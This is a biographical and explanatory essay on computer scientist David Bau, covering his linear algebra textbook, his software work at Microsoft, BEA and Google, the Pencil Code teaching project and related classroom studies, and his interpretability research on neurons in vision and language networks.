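# David Bau: from software engineering to the study of neural networks

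## The textbook and the years as a software engineer

David Bau is a computer scientist who studies what happens inside trained neural networks. He came to the subject late. Before he began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015, he co-wrote a standard textbook on matrix computation and spent about two decades building commercial software, mostly for Microsoft and Google. As of late 2026, he is an assistant professor at Northeastern University's Khoury College of Computer Sciences in Boston and directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that researchers use to inspect and alter large AI models.

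The dates below come from Bau's CV. Northeastern University lists the same three degrees and the same post. It names Google, BEA and Crossgain as earlier employers, but not Microsoft.

| Years | Place | Degree or work |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | Harvard College | A.B. in mathematics |
| 1992–1994 | Cornell University | M.S. in computer science |
| 1993–2000 | Microsoft | Internet Explorer, .NET and other projects |
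| 2000–2003 | Crossgain, then BEA Systems | WebLogic Workshop, XML Beans |
| 2004–2015 | Google | Google Talk, web search, Image Search |
| 2013– | Pencil Code | Director of a project that teaches programming |
| 2015–2021 | MIT | Ph.D. in electrical engineering and computer science |
| 2021–2022 | Harvard University | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 2022– | Northeastern University | Assistant professor; director of NDIF from 2024 |

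A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, and its behavior comes from data instead of rules written by hand. Each unit, or neuron, combines the numbers it receives and passes on a new number, called its activation. How strongly one unit affects another depends on a learned number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all its weights, but the printout explains very little. Interpretability is research into what a trained network computes internally and how that produces its behavior.

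Take two neurons that receive the same two inputs. The first has weights 3 and 0, the second 4 and 5. Programmers store such weights in a matrix, a grid of numbers, here with one row for each neuron:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

If both inputs are 1, the first neuron gets 3×1 + 0×1 = 3 and the second gets 4×1 + 5×1 = 9. (A neuron in a real network usually applies one more simple step to this sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.) Computing these sums is called matrix-vector multiplication. Networks do an enormous amount of it, and Bau's textbook, published some twenty years before his first papers on neural networks, starts with it.

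### *Numerical Linear Algebra*

Numerical linear algebra is the study of how to calculate with matrices on a computer, which keeps only a limited number of digits for each number. Lloyd N. Trefethen taught the subject at MIT and then at Cornell. The standard reference at the time was *Matrix Computations* by Gene Golub and Charles Van Loan, which Trefethen (2022), in *Some Recollections of Trefethen and Bau*, calls a masterpiece but too much for a course. He wanted a shorter book, in an order that would not bore students "with Gaussian elimination in lecture 1" (Gaussian elimination is the school method of solving equations by subtracting multiples of one from another). When Bau arrived at Cornell, Trefethen asked him to take thorough notes of the lectures. They turned the notes into a book, which the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics published in 1997. Bau gives the same account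 of the book's origin on his personal website.

Trefethen remembers Bau as a Ph.D. student, while Bau writes of earning a master's degree. Both may be right, since some students enter doctoral programs and leave with a master's.

Trefethen writes that Bau "contributed hugely" and credits him with the book's first sentence, "You already know the formula for matrix-vector multiplication." He also thinks the book benefited from having a co-author who was new to the subject. The figures are programs in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages, and Trefethen recalls that Bau had become a "PostScript hacker".

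One remark that Trefethen singles out as a favorite gives a fair idea of the book's style. It concerns the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal factor Q, whose columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and a triangular factor R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. Students usually learn the two well-known methods for computing it as unrelated recipes. Therem​ark describes the Gram-Schmidt method as triangular orthogonalization, because it applies triangular matrices until the columns are perpendicular, and Householder's method as orthogonal triangularization, because it applies orthogonal matrices until the matrix is triangular. The difference matters in practice because Householder's method is less sensitive to rounding errors.

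The book's more consequential choice was to put the singular value decomposition (SVD) near the front. Trefethen recalls that in 1997 many mathematical scientists were barely aware of the SVD, and textbooks treated it as an accessory to some other problem, such as fitting a formula to data. He says the book "may have been" the first textbook to present it as a fundamental topic. The case for doing so is geometric, and the book illustrates it on page 26. Every matrix turns a sphere into a stretched sphere, called a hyperellipse. In two dimensions, a circle becomes an ellipse.

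The matrix $A$ above shows how this works. Take a point $(x, y)$ on the circle of radius 1, so that $x^2+y^2=1$. Multiplying by $A$ sends it to $(3x,\ 4x+5y)$, and the squared distance of the new point from the center is

$$(3x)^2+(4x+5y)^2 = 25x^2+40xy+25y^2 = 25+40xy.$$

On the circle, $xy$ ranges from −½, when $x=-y$, to ½, when $x=y$, so the squared distance ranges from 5 to 45. The ellipse therefore has half-axes of √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24, and these lengths are the singular values of $A$. The input directions that produce them, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, and so are their outputs, (3, 9) and (3, −1). The SVD consists of perpendicular input directions, the perpendicular output directions they go to, and the amount of stretching along each.

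A student who has this picture early can learn a lot about a matrix from it. For instance, the ratio of the half-axes is 3, so multiplying by $A$ can increase a small relative error in the input at most threefold. For a matrix whose ellipse is nearly flat, the ratio is huge, and rounding errors can ruin the answer.

The SVD also breaks a matrix into the simplest possible pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\4.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

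Each piece is the product of one column and one row. Mathematicians call such a product a rank-one matrix, because all its outputs lie on a single line, the line of the column. Adding a product of this kind to an existing matrix is a rank-one change, and it can alter the matrix's response to a chosen input. Suppose that $A$ should answer (1, 1) with (5, 9) instead of (3, 9):

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

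The new matrix does send (1, 1) to (5, 9). It still sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), because the row (0.5, 0.5) multiplied by (1, −1) gives zero. The row determines which inputs the change affects and how strongly, and the column determines what is added to their outputs. The change also affects inputs that lie only partly in the chosen direction, such as (1, 0), whose output moves from (3, 4) to (4, 4). About twenty-five years later, Bau and his colleagues used rank-one changes to edit the weights of a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of text.

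### Microsoft and BEA

Meanwhile, Bau wrote software. He started at Microsoft as an intern on Charles Simonyi's Intentional Programming, an experimental programming tool, and later worked on Blackbird, a media platform for the MSN online service, and on parts of the Common Language Runtime, the engine that runs .NET programs. He has written most about Internet Explorer 4, where he was on Adam Bosworth's team, working on a project code-named Trident.

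A browser receives a page as HTML text. A parser turns the text into a tree of elements, such as headings and images, called the Document Object Model. In Internet Explorer 4, scripts (small programs inside the page) could change any part of the tree, even while the rest of the page was still arriving. Because a script halfway down a page might change the document, the parser can't safely build the rest until the script has run. But if the parser simply waits, the network connection sits idle and the page loads more slowly.

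Bau describes his own contribution as an incremental parser, which processed text as it arrived, and a preloader. The preloader looked ahead in the text for links to images and other files, and fetched them in parallel on the guess that the page would need them. Scripts ran one at a time and always worked with a consistent document tree. In such a design, a wrong guess causes a needless download but doesn't affect the page itself. Current browsers still look ahead like this. Bau also calls Internet Explorer 4, his own team's product, the first Ajax browser. Ajax is a later name for pages that fetch new data and redraw part of themselves without a full reload. He says only that he "helped create" the browser's document model.

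In 2000 Bau joined Crossgain. BEA Systems, a maker of software for corporate servers, then bought the company, and according to Bau's CV he led the design of WebLogic Workshop there. The tool was meant to help Java programmers create services that other programs call over a network. The titles of two BEA patents indicate the method. One is for an "annotation based development platform for asynchronous web services", the other for creating network services from "source code annotations". The programmer writes ordinary Java and attaches short notes to it, and the platform supplies the networking functions that the notes specify. "Asynchronous" means that the answer to a request may come much later than the request, which is tedious to program by hand. Bau shares the first patent with Bosworth, Gary Burd, Rod Chavez and Kyle Marvin, and the second with Marvin, Chavez and two others.

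XML Beans came out of the same company. XML is a text format that labels each piece of data with named tags, and an XML Schema defines the tags and types of data that a document may contain. Companies were using XML to exchange orders and records, but their Java programs worked with objects, which organize data differently. In *XML Beans*, Seeley (2003) quotes Frank Martinez, an executive at a firm that worked closely with BEA, on the "impedance mismatch" between XML and Java objects.

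The design rested on two principles, which Bau explained in *The Design of XMLBeans (Part 1)* (2003). One, type correspondence, gives every schema type exactly one Java class and arranges the classes in the same family tree as the types. Java's built-in `String` could not serve as the class for the schema's text type, because the schema has more specialized text types that descend from the basic one, and Java does not allow any class to descend from `String`. XMLBeans therefore supplied two Java types for each simple schema type: a formal class, such as `XmlString`, that fits into the family tree, and a plain Java type, such as `String`, for convenience.

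The second principle, node correspondence, gives every element and attribute in a document its own Java object. Bau's example in *The Design of XMLBeans (Part 2)* (2003) is an account history with the entries open, buy, sell, buy, sell, the last of which carries a note. A Java object with separate lists of purchases and sales would lose the order in which they alternated. With one object per entry, nothing is lost, and a program can change one value in a document and write everything else back as it was.

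JAXB, the rival Java standard, covered only a fairly small subset of XML Schema. Bau (2003) objected that its design ruled out substituting one type for a related one, handled new versions of a schema poorly, and often produced Java code that was hard to read. He had a stake in the comparison. BEA made the same selling point to IT World Canada, saying that XMLBeans kept the fidelity of the raw XML data.

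Bau has described his role in XML Beans in different ways. In November 2003, when the project was new to the open-source Apache Foundation, he called himself "a contributor". In his CV he says he "created" the compiler, and on his website he calls it "my team's implementation". He also writes on the website that the project taught him how to build complex systems that people can still understand, which is to prefer faithful and transparent representations of data to simple interfaces that hide what is inside. He wrote this later, as an interpretability researcher, but the 2003 articles already argued for keeping all of the data in view.

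### Google Talk

Bau joined Google in 2004, and on August 24, 2005, he announced Google Talk on the company's blog. *Google gets to talking* (Bau, 2005) described a small program that let Gmail users send instant messages and make free voice calls. It differed from the many similar programs because its service ran on an open protocol.

A protocol is a set of rules for how computers exchange messages, and it is open if anyone may read the rules and build software that follows them. Email uses open protocols. The sending server uses the part of the address after the @ sign to find the recipient's server and delivers the message there, even if a different company runs that server. The big instant-messaging services of 2005 did not connect like this, so people needed an account on each one that their friends used. Google Talk adopted XMPP (Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol), an open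 standard that lets chat servers exchange messages roughly as email servers do. "Presence" means information about who is online.

XMPP lets people connect to Google's server with a program Google didn't make, and it lets Google's server exchange messages with servers run by others. The second arrangement, called federation, allows people on rival services to talk to each other. Google Talk launched with only the first. In his post, Bau promised federation and mentioned work under way with EarthLink, an internet provider, and Sipphone, an internet telephone company. Federation arrived on January 17, 2006, when Jazayeri (2006), in *Open federation for Google Talk*, explained it to users by comparing it to email and to calls between phone companies. InternetNews' *Google Talk Opens Up* (2006) called it the "one key critical feature" that the first version had lacked.

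Voice calls needed their own rules, and in December 2005 the Jabber Software Foundation, which looked after XMPP, introduced two proposed extensions, Jingle and Jingle Audio, that describe how two programs set up a call. On the same day Google released libjingle, the code Google Talk used to negotiate and maintain voice connections directly between two users' computers, so that other developers could build it into their own programs. Sean Egan, the engineer who announced the release, wrote in *Jingle All The Way* that helping to develop a network based on open standards was the most exciting part of the job.

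Egan's post is a reminder that Google Talk was a group effort. Bau states in his CV that he created the product and the team, recruited engineers and worked on all aspects of the technology. Georges Harik, the Google director who oversaw Google Talk, gave a slightly different account in Search Engine Watch's *Where Did Google Talk Come From?*, saying that a number of engineers in the Kirkland, Washington, office took an interest in instant messaging early in 2005 and had a product within months. A team member's launch-day post, *Welcome to Google Talk!* (2005), also places most of the development in Kirkland. Bau wrote at the time that the team was spread across Kirkland, Mountain View, Pittsburgh and Philadelphia. These accounts are compatible, and Google had Bau write the announcement, which fits a leading role.

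The team's ambition went beyond one product. The launch-day post described a goal of making instant messaging "as open as the web or email". Instant messaging did not become that open, and in May 2013 Google announced Hangouts, which, according to Google's notice to developers, "will replace Google Talk and does not support XMPP".

On his website, Bau blames Microsoft. He writes that the open protocols came under "asymmetric attack", with Microsoft offering compatibility in only one direction, and that Google "relented and reverted to a closed network". A closed service that lets its customers contact people on an open service, but not the other way around, gives its customers a larger network than the open service can. It therefore benefits from federation that the open company has to support.

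Google's chief executive, Larry Page, made the same complaint in public at the company's developer conference in May 2013. He said that Google had long offered to interoperate on instant messaging. GeekWire, which checked his words against the video, quoted him as saying that Microsoft had interoperated with Google that week but was "not doing the reverse". Page was referring to the addition of Google Talk to Microsoft's mail service, Outlook.com, according to TechRadar's *Larry Page*.

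However, the timing casts doubt on Bau's version. Techyes' *Pick your poison*, a copy of a report from The Verge, put Microsoft's announcement only about 27 hours earlier and called Page's lament "deeply ironic". Hangouts replaced three messaging products and could not have been built in that time, so Microsoft's move that week can't have caused the decision to make it a closed system. Bau may, though, have a longer history of one-way dealing in mind.

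Google gave a different reason. In *Google Argues It Had to Use Proprietary Tech in Hangouts*, a spokeswoman said that "no company has been willing to join our efforts" in seven years. This was not literally true, since Jazayeri had written in 2006 that many companies and universities already federated, but it fairly described the other large messaging services. She also complained that federation had exposed users to spam, and that XMPP predated smartphones, did not address their battery and bandwidth limits, and defined audio and video poorly.

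The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not accept that the technical reasons settled the matter, since Google could have published any new protocol Hangouts needed and let others connect. The EFF also pointed out that users would see contacts on outside servers stop appearing as available, with no explanation. It quoted an earlier policy statement in which Google (2006) had promised people a choice of service provider.

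The change took longer than Bau's summary suggests. Third-party programs could still connect to Google's chat servers in 2013. The old service still exchanged messages with some outside servers in March 2015, though insecurely, according to fippo (2015) in *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk*, published on the XMPP Standards Foundation's website.

Bau, Page and the spokeswoman agree on the main point, that the large rivals would not open their networks in return. That seems the best-supported explanation for why federation never spread. It doesn't fully explain why Google closed its own network. The company's wish for one product that would work well on phones probably mattered more to that decision than Bau allows. According to his CV, he had left the project in 2007, so he writes about the events of 2013 as a Google engineer from another department. He still regards open real-time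 communication as an "unfulfilled dream for the internet".

### Google Search and Image Search

After Google Talk, Bau worked in 2007 and 2008 on how Google's search engine handled queries and web pages about people. One result was a 2008 paper with Ming Zhao, Jay Yagnik and Hartwig Adam on learning to recognize faces in web videos, the earliest of Bau's listed publications to deal with machine learning on images.

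From 2009 to 2015 he led teams on Google Image Search. Bau describes three projects in his CV. The first allowed newsworthy pictures to rank within minutes of appearing on the web. The second replaced separate pages of results with one long scrolling page, which required new serving infrastructure because a single search now had to deliver a thousand images at a time. The third put clusters of related searches at the top of the page, so that people with vague queries could choose the kind of picture they meant. These descriptions are Bau's own, and he has published much less about how these systems worked than about XML Beans.

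Bau was still at Google when he started Pencil Code, a website for teaching programming, in 2013. He left two years later to become a doctoral student.

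## Pencil Code and the turn to neural networks

Pencil Code lets beginners program with both blocks and text in one editor, while most tools for learning to program offer only one or the other. In a block-based tool such as Scratch, beginners drag pieces from a menu and snap them together, and pieces that don't fit won't connect. In a text-based language they type every character, as professionals do, and one missing bracket can stop the program from running. Many introductory courses start with blocks and change to text later, and some students find the change hard. In Pencil Code, a learner can build a program from blocks, click a button to see it as text, edit the text and switch back.

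According to its team page, Pencil Code was the fifth version of a set of tools that Bau, his son Anthony and some friends had made for programming classes they taught. The ability to switch between blocks and text came late. Anthony Bau, who worked on the project in high school, wrote the two-way editor, Droplet, after Hal Abelson observed that the perceived gap between the two was a significant problem. Abelson, an MIT professor and author of an influential computer science textbook, was coordinating a similar project, App Inventor, at Google's Boston office, where David Bau sat near his desk.

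### One program in two forms

Many Pencil Code programs steer a "turtle", a pointer that draws a line as it moves. The site's main language is CoffeeScript, a compact relative of JavaScript. This program draws a red square:

```
pen red
for [1..4]
  fd 100
  rt 90
```

The first line gives the turtle a red pen, and the second repeats the indented lines four times. Each time, the turtle goes forward 100 units and turns right 90 degrees. After four turns, it is back where it started.

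To make the same program from blocks, the learner drags out a `pen` block, puts a loop block under it, and drops an `fd` and an `rt` block into the loop. The loop block wraps around these two, so the learner can see what repeats without knowing that indentation matters. The blocks show the actual words of the language, so learners read code like `fd 100` many times before typing any themselves.

Suppose the learner now wants a pentagon, or any other regular shape. In text mode, that takes a few keystrokes:

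```
n = 5
pen red
for [1..n]
  fd 100
  rt 360/n
```

The turns have to add up to 360 degrees, so each turn in a five-sided shape is 72 degrees. To calculate this in block mode, the learner would have to find a division block, drag it into place and fill its two holes. If the learner types `360/n` in text mode instead, the editor displays it as a division block after the switch back to block mode.

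This works because the text is the real program, and the editor produces the blocks by parsing it. However, people can make mistakes in text that blocks would have ruled out. *Learnable Programming* (2017), a review of block-based tools by Bau, Gray and colleagues, explains that the editor can turn a simple mistake into a special error block, but a complicated one may prevent it from switching back to blocks. The review also explains why blocks help. A beginner who reads the JavaScript line `for (var i = 0; i < 50; i++) { }` faces seventeen separate words, numbers and punctuation marks, far more than people can comfortably hold in mind. An expert sees only an ordinary counting loop and the limit 50. A loop block with one slot for the limit lets the beginner see the line the same way.

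### Does switching help people learn?

In his CV, Bau counts 200,000 students on Pencil Code's own site and "tens of millions" through Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, and CS First, Google's coding curriculum. In *Transitioning from introductory block-based and text-based environments to professional programming languages*, the education researchers Weintrop and Wilensky (2019) note that Code.org uses Droplet in a tool named App Lab, but they don't count its users.

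On his website, Bau cites a study of middle-school students as a sign that moving between blocks and text aids learning. He published it in 2015 with Anthony Bau, Matthew Dawson and Sydney Pickens, who had all worked on Pencil Code. According to a summary in *Dual-Modality Instruction and Learning* (Blanchard, Gardner-McCune and Anthony, 2020), eight students with no programming experience came to four after-school sessions, where they could use either blocks or text. They all worked mostly in blocks on the first day, but by the last they used text 95 percent of the time.

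That is encouraging, but it shows only which mode eight children preferred, not whether they learned more than they would have with text alone. The preference does seem to be real. *Between a Block and a Typeface* (Weintrop and Wilensky, 2017) reports that Matsuzawa and colleagues also saw students move to text on their own in a Java course with a different two-way editor. Weintrop and Holbert found that learners who had moved to text went back to blocks when they met something new.

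For evidence about learning, the best place to start is a set of classroom comparisons by David Weintrop and Uri Wilensky, although they deliberately left switching out. They made a version of Pencil Code that locked each student into one mode. For *Comparing Block-Based and Text-Based Programming in High School Computer Science Classrooms* (2017), they followed 60 students at a selective public high school, in two classes of 30 with the same teacher and the same lessons. For five weeks, one class used blocks and the other text. A third class of 30 used a mixed editor, in which blocks turned into text as soon as students dropped them into the program. Then everyone spent ten weeks on Java. These are the average scores on a 30-question test:

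| Class | At the start | After 5 weeks | After 10 more weeks, in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 54.3% | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Mixed editor | 53.4% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Text | 51.7% | 58.8% | 64.7% |

After five weeks the blocks class was almost eight points ahead of the text class, a statistically significant difference, and its students were more interested in taking further computer science courses. The classes did not differ in confidence or enjoyment. The text students were more likely to think their work resembled what professionals do. Only one class used each editor, so some of the gap could come from other differences between the classes, such as the text class meeting an hour later in the day.

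After ten weeks of Java, the blocks class had lost both its lead and its extra interest. Weintrop and Wilensky suggest two explanations, both consistent with the scores. What the students learned with blocks may not have carried over to Java, so they stalled while the other class caught up. Or both classes may have reached the limit of what these lessons could teach, and the blocks class got there sooner.

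The results for the mixed editor are less clear. Weintrop and Wilensky report that this class was also significantly ahead of the text class after five weeks, but the test statistics they print are the same as those for the blocks class, which looks like a copying error. The mixed-editor students found conditional (if-then) statements harder to use than the blocks students did.

Jeremiah Blanchard, who worked on a Python mode for Pencil Code, came closer to testing the switch between blocks and text. For *Effects of Code Representation on Student Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Programming* (2019), he and his colleagues divided six eighth-grade classes, with 129 participants, into three groups. One went straight from blocks to text, one used the two-way editor for five days in between, and one used text throughout. Afterwards, 5 of 27 students in the two-way group thought text was easier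 than blocks, compared with 1 of 12 in the direct group. But 56 percent of the two-way group still found text frustrating or hard, about the same as the 53 percent in the direct group and more than the 33 percent in the text-only group. Only 74 students answered the final survey, and the paper covers attitudes, not test results.

The 2020 study by Blanchard and colleagues reports test results from 673 students in an introductory university course. In the first semester, 248 students learned with text only. In the second, 425 students saw both blocks and text in lectures and could install a plug-in for switching between them. From the first semester to the second, the average score on questions about reading code and definitions rose from 58 to 85 percent on the first midterm and from 66 to 72 percent on the final exam. On a standard programming test from outside the course, the two groups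 scored about the same, 51.6 and 50.1 percent.

Blanchard and colleagues suspect that the outside test was too hard and too coarse to pick up the difference. They can also point out that the groups did equally well on questions that asked them to write code about inheritance, a topic the blocks could not represent. But some students in the second group may have seen the reading questions in advance, because the researchers compared only those that had appeared in both semesters. The gain was a more believable 7 points on the first midterm's code-writing questions, which changed between semesters. The students were also not a random sample, since each group was whoever took the course that semester.

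So blocks probably help in the first weeks, and students who can switch to text do so. It is still unclear whether switching teaches them more.

### Why Bau left Google

Bau wanted Pencil Code to do more than raise test scores. He wrote in *Reinvention* (2017) that computers are meant for humans to program, but "we create computers that program humans instead." He had been working on what he calls "the social algorithm of search", and he wanted the industry to turn from algorithms that manipulate behavior to "tools that amplify imagination". He doesn't explain how search programs people. Presumably he means that a ranking influences what many people read and believe, while hardly any of them can inspect or change it. People who can program have at least some power over computers in return.

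Google supported this work. Pencil Code's team page thanks five Google managers, and a 2015 conference biography from the Computer Science Teachers Association still lists Bau as a Google engineer and the creator of Pencil Code. By his own account, he left Google because his talks with Abelson convinced him that "changing society cannot be done only by making widgets", and that someone also has to put into words the ideas that frame how everybody thinks. To do that, he decided to become a researcher.

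At MIT, Bau meant to keep working on making programming easier to learn. Rob Miller, a professor who worked on the same subject, mentored him. But Bau spent most of the first year on required courses, and he writes that his one academic contribution was a review paper, evidently *Learnable Programming*.

### From programming to opaque networks

Two of those courses changed his direction. Bau described them in *Starting at MIT* (2015), a blog post from September of that year. One was on the security of computer systems and the other on computer vision with deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers of neurons. (The post also settles the question of his status at Cornell. He had started a doctorate there, passed the qualifying exams and left with a master's.)

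Bau had spent years teaching people to program "intentionally", to decide what they wanted software to do and then make it do that. In the security class, he saw that attackers can defeat a system even when its makers have done their best. He then saw systems built "without detailed intention" beating carefully designed ones in the vision class. He asked how people could still make software on purpose, improve it or judge it.

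In *Reinvention*, he turns the question into a conclusion he calls horrifying: "Humanity is rapidly losing its ability to program its computers." His reasoning seems to be that people control computers by deciding what each part of a program does, but nobody decides what each neuron in a neural network is for, because training sets the weights. If such networks do more of the work, even a public that has learned to program would have less control over its machines.

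A neural network is harder to correct than a hand-written program. Someone who wants the drawing program to make a pentagon instead of a square can see which numbers to change. When a vision network labels a bicycle as a motorcycle, no line of code is wrong. Engineers can add more pictures of bicycles and retrain the network, which often fixes the mistake, but they can't easily tell what else they have changed. They can test for side effects only on the pictures they think to try.

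But this is a loss of only precise control. People still choose the examples and the goal of training, decide where to use the network, and can withdraw it. The security class should have shown that writing every line doesn't guarantee control either, since programmers had written all the software that the students were learning to break. Control depends more on understanding software than on having written it. Bau comes close to saying this when he writes that "opaque computing" was the underlying problem in both fields. He goes too far when he adds that these problems did not exist when he started in computer science. In November 1988, during his first term at Harvard, a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet through security holes.

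Bau and four coauthors take a milder view in *Learnable Programming*. They warn against assuming that tomorrow's programmers will use today's languages, since each generation changes what counts as "real code". By that standard, training a network could be a new kind of programming, for which people don't yet have good tools.

This seems closer to the truth, and Bau's later research supports it. By 2020, he and his colleagues had shown that a person could change a rule inside an image-generating network by editing its weights directly, without training it on new data. People can therefore have some control over a system that nobody wrote, though someone who can change one rule may understand very little of the rest of the network.

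Bau's first worry, about computers that program people, is a different problem, because a company could understand every part of its ranking system and use that knowledge to manipulate people more effectively. Pencil Code was for the public, whereas the results of neural network research go first to experts, who may or may not use them on the public's behalf. He doesn't address this gap in his 2017 posts.

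They also describe the career change with hindsight. *Reinvention* dates from May 2017, almost two years after the move and a month after he announced his first paper on understanding neural networks. The 2015 post confirms the two classes and the question they raised, but it is cheerful ("it's very fun to go back to school") and doesn't mention Abelson, Miller, or any discontent with search. He may have left these out of a short post, or the story may have become tidier once he knew what the move had led to.

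By April 2017, Bau had settled on studying neural networks. In a blog post announcing the paper *Network Dissection* (2017), he called them "self-programming systems" and wrote that engineers were building them into everyday life without knowing how they worked. He wanted to preserve "human comprehension and control", and he thought the first step was to measure how much of a network people could understand.

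## Research at MIT and Harvard on what networks learn

Bau did the measuring in Antonio Torralba's computer vision group at MIT. Bolei Zhou, Torralba and others there had already studied a network that sorted photographs by type of place, such as kitchen or coast. Its training labels named only places, yet human raters found that some of its neurons responded to particular objects, including one that responded to table lamps.

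Such findings depended on people inspecting pictures for each neuron. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and three colleagues replaced this inspection with a score so that they could compare whole networks.

### Matching neurons to concepts

The networks in the study process an image patch by patch, and each neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each patch. The method has four steps:

1. Collect images with labels that show where each concept appears. The team merged five existing collections, covering objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors.
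2. Run all the images through the network, and find the level that a neuron's activation exceeds in only 0.5 percent of patches.
3. Enlarge the neuron's grid to the size of the image and mark the area above that level.
4. Compare the marked area with the labeled area for every concept.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union (IoU), with the pixels added up over the whole collection:

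$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in at least one of the areas}}$$

Suppose a neuron's marked areas cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together the areas cover 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

Bau and Zhou tested each neuron on 1,197 concepts. They don't explain why the classes in their table add up to 1,376. A neuron got the label of its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low for areas of equal size, which pass if they share about 8 percent of their pixels. It is harder to reach for large concepts, because a neuron can mark only 0.5 percent of the total area. If a concept covers 10 percent of that area, a neuron can score at most 0.05, even if everything it marks is correct. Other thresholds changed the number of labeled neurons but not the ranking of the networks.

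In the last layer the team checked, people found 194 of the 256 neurons interpretable. For those neurons, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones, because the collection had too few names for simple colors and textures.

A neuron that matches lamps could still do so by accident. Christian Szegedy and others had reported in 2013 that random mixtures of neurons were just as interpretable as single neurons, and if concepts turn up in almost any mixture, single neurons deserve no special attention. To test this, Bau and Zhou mixed the neurons. For two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$, this means replacing the activations with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, which is a rotation. The rotation loses no information, and if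 the next layer undoes it, the network labels every image exactly as before.

Bau and his colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 neurons in one layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, generating the rotation with the Gram-Schmidt method described in Bau's textbook. The number of different concepts that had a matching neuron fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Individual neurons therefore matched more concepts than random mixtures of neurons did, although the network's accuracy did not depend on this. Batch normalization, a common training technique, also clearly reduced the number of matches while leaving accuracy about the same (50.5 percent instead of 50.0).

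### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The rotation test shows that neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. It can't show that each neuron responds to only one concept, because the method uses only a neuron's strongest activations and keeps only the best label. Other researchers soon found a famous counterexample, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

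By 2023 this was the standard view of language models too. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and instead trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into parts that were easier to interpret.

Evidence from 2026 again supports using neurons as the units of analysis. Most of it concerns the neurons in a language model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), blocks that process one piece of text at a time. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

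Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find a standard example of superposition, in which a car concept seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation still needs explaining. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), presents neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

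In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the prompt is about a password cracker called John the Ripper, and also when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its inputs mix hacking with the Bible, but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still do unrelated jobs on different occasions.

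Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds, but not in the neurons. Readable neurons also don't make a model easy to read. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 percent of its neurons, compared with 37.9 percent for the smallest, but that was about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text.

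The strong claim made in 2023 that neurons are the wrong thing to look at now seems mistaken. Bau and Zhou had better reasons for studying single neurons than most of the field believed a few years later, though their evidence came only from image networks and relied on a generous scoring rule.

### From correlation to cause

A neuron that is active wherever there is a tree may have nothing to do with how the network handles trees. One can test this by changing the neuron and watching what happens. This is easiest in an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, because the effect is visible. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used generators from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real photographs.

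They began by matching neurons to objects much as before, except that another network labeled the generated pictures. Then they switched groups of neurons off by setting their activations to zero, or on by setting them to a fixed value typical of the object. They measured a group's causal effect on, say, trees as the average amount of tree in the pictures with the group on, minus the average amount with it off. Since objects usually depended on several neurons, they searched for the group with the largest effect.

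Switching off the neurons associated with trees in a network that generates images of churches removed the trees and left the buildings intact. In images of conference rooms, switching off groups of 20 of the 512 neurons was enough to remove most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished. Bau and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat tables and chairs as essential to a conference room.

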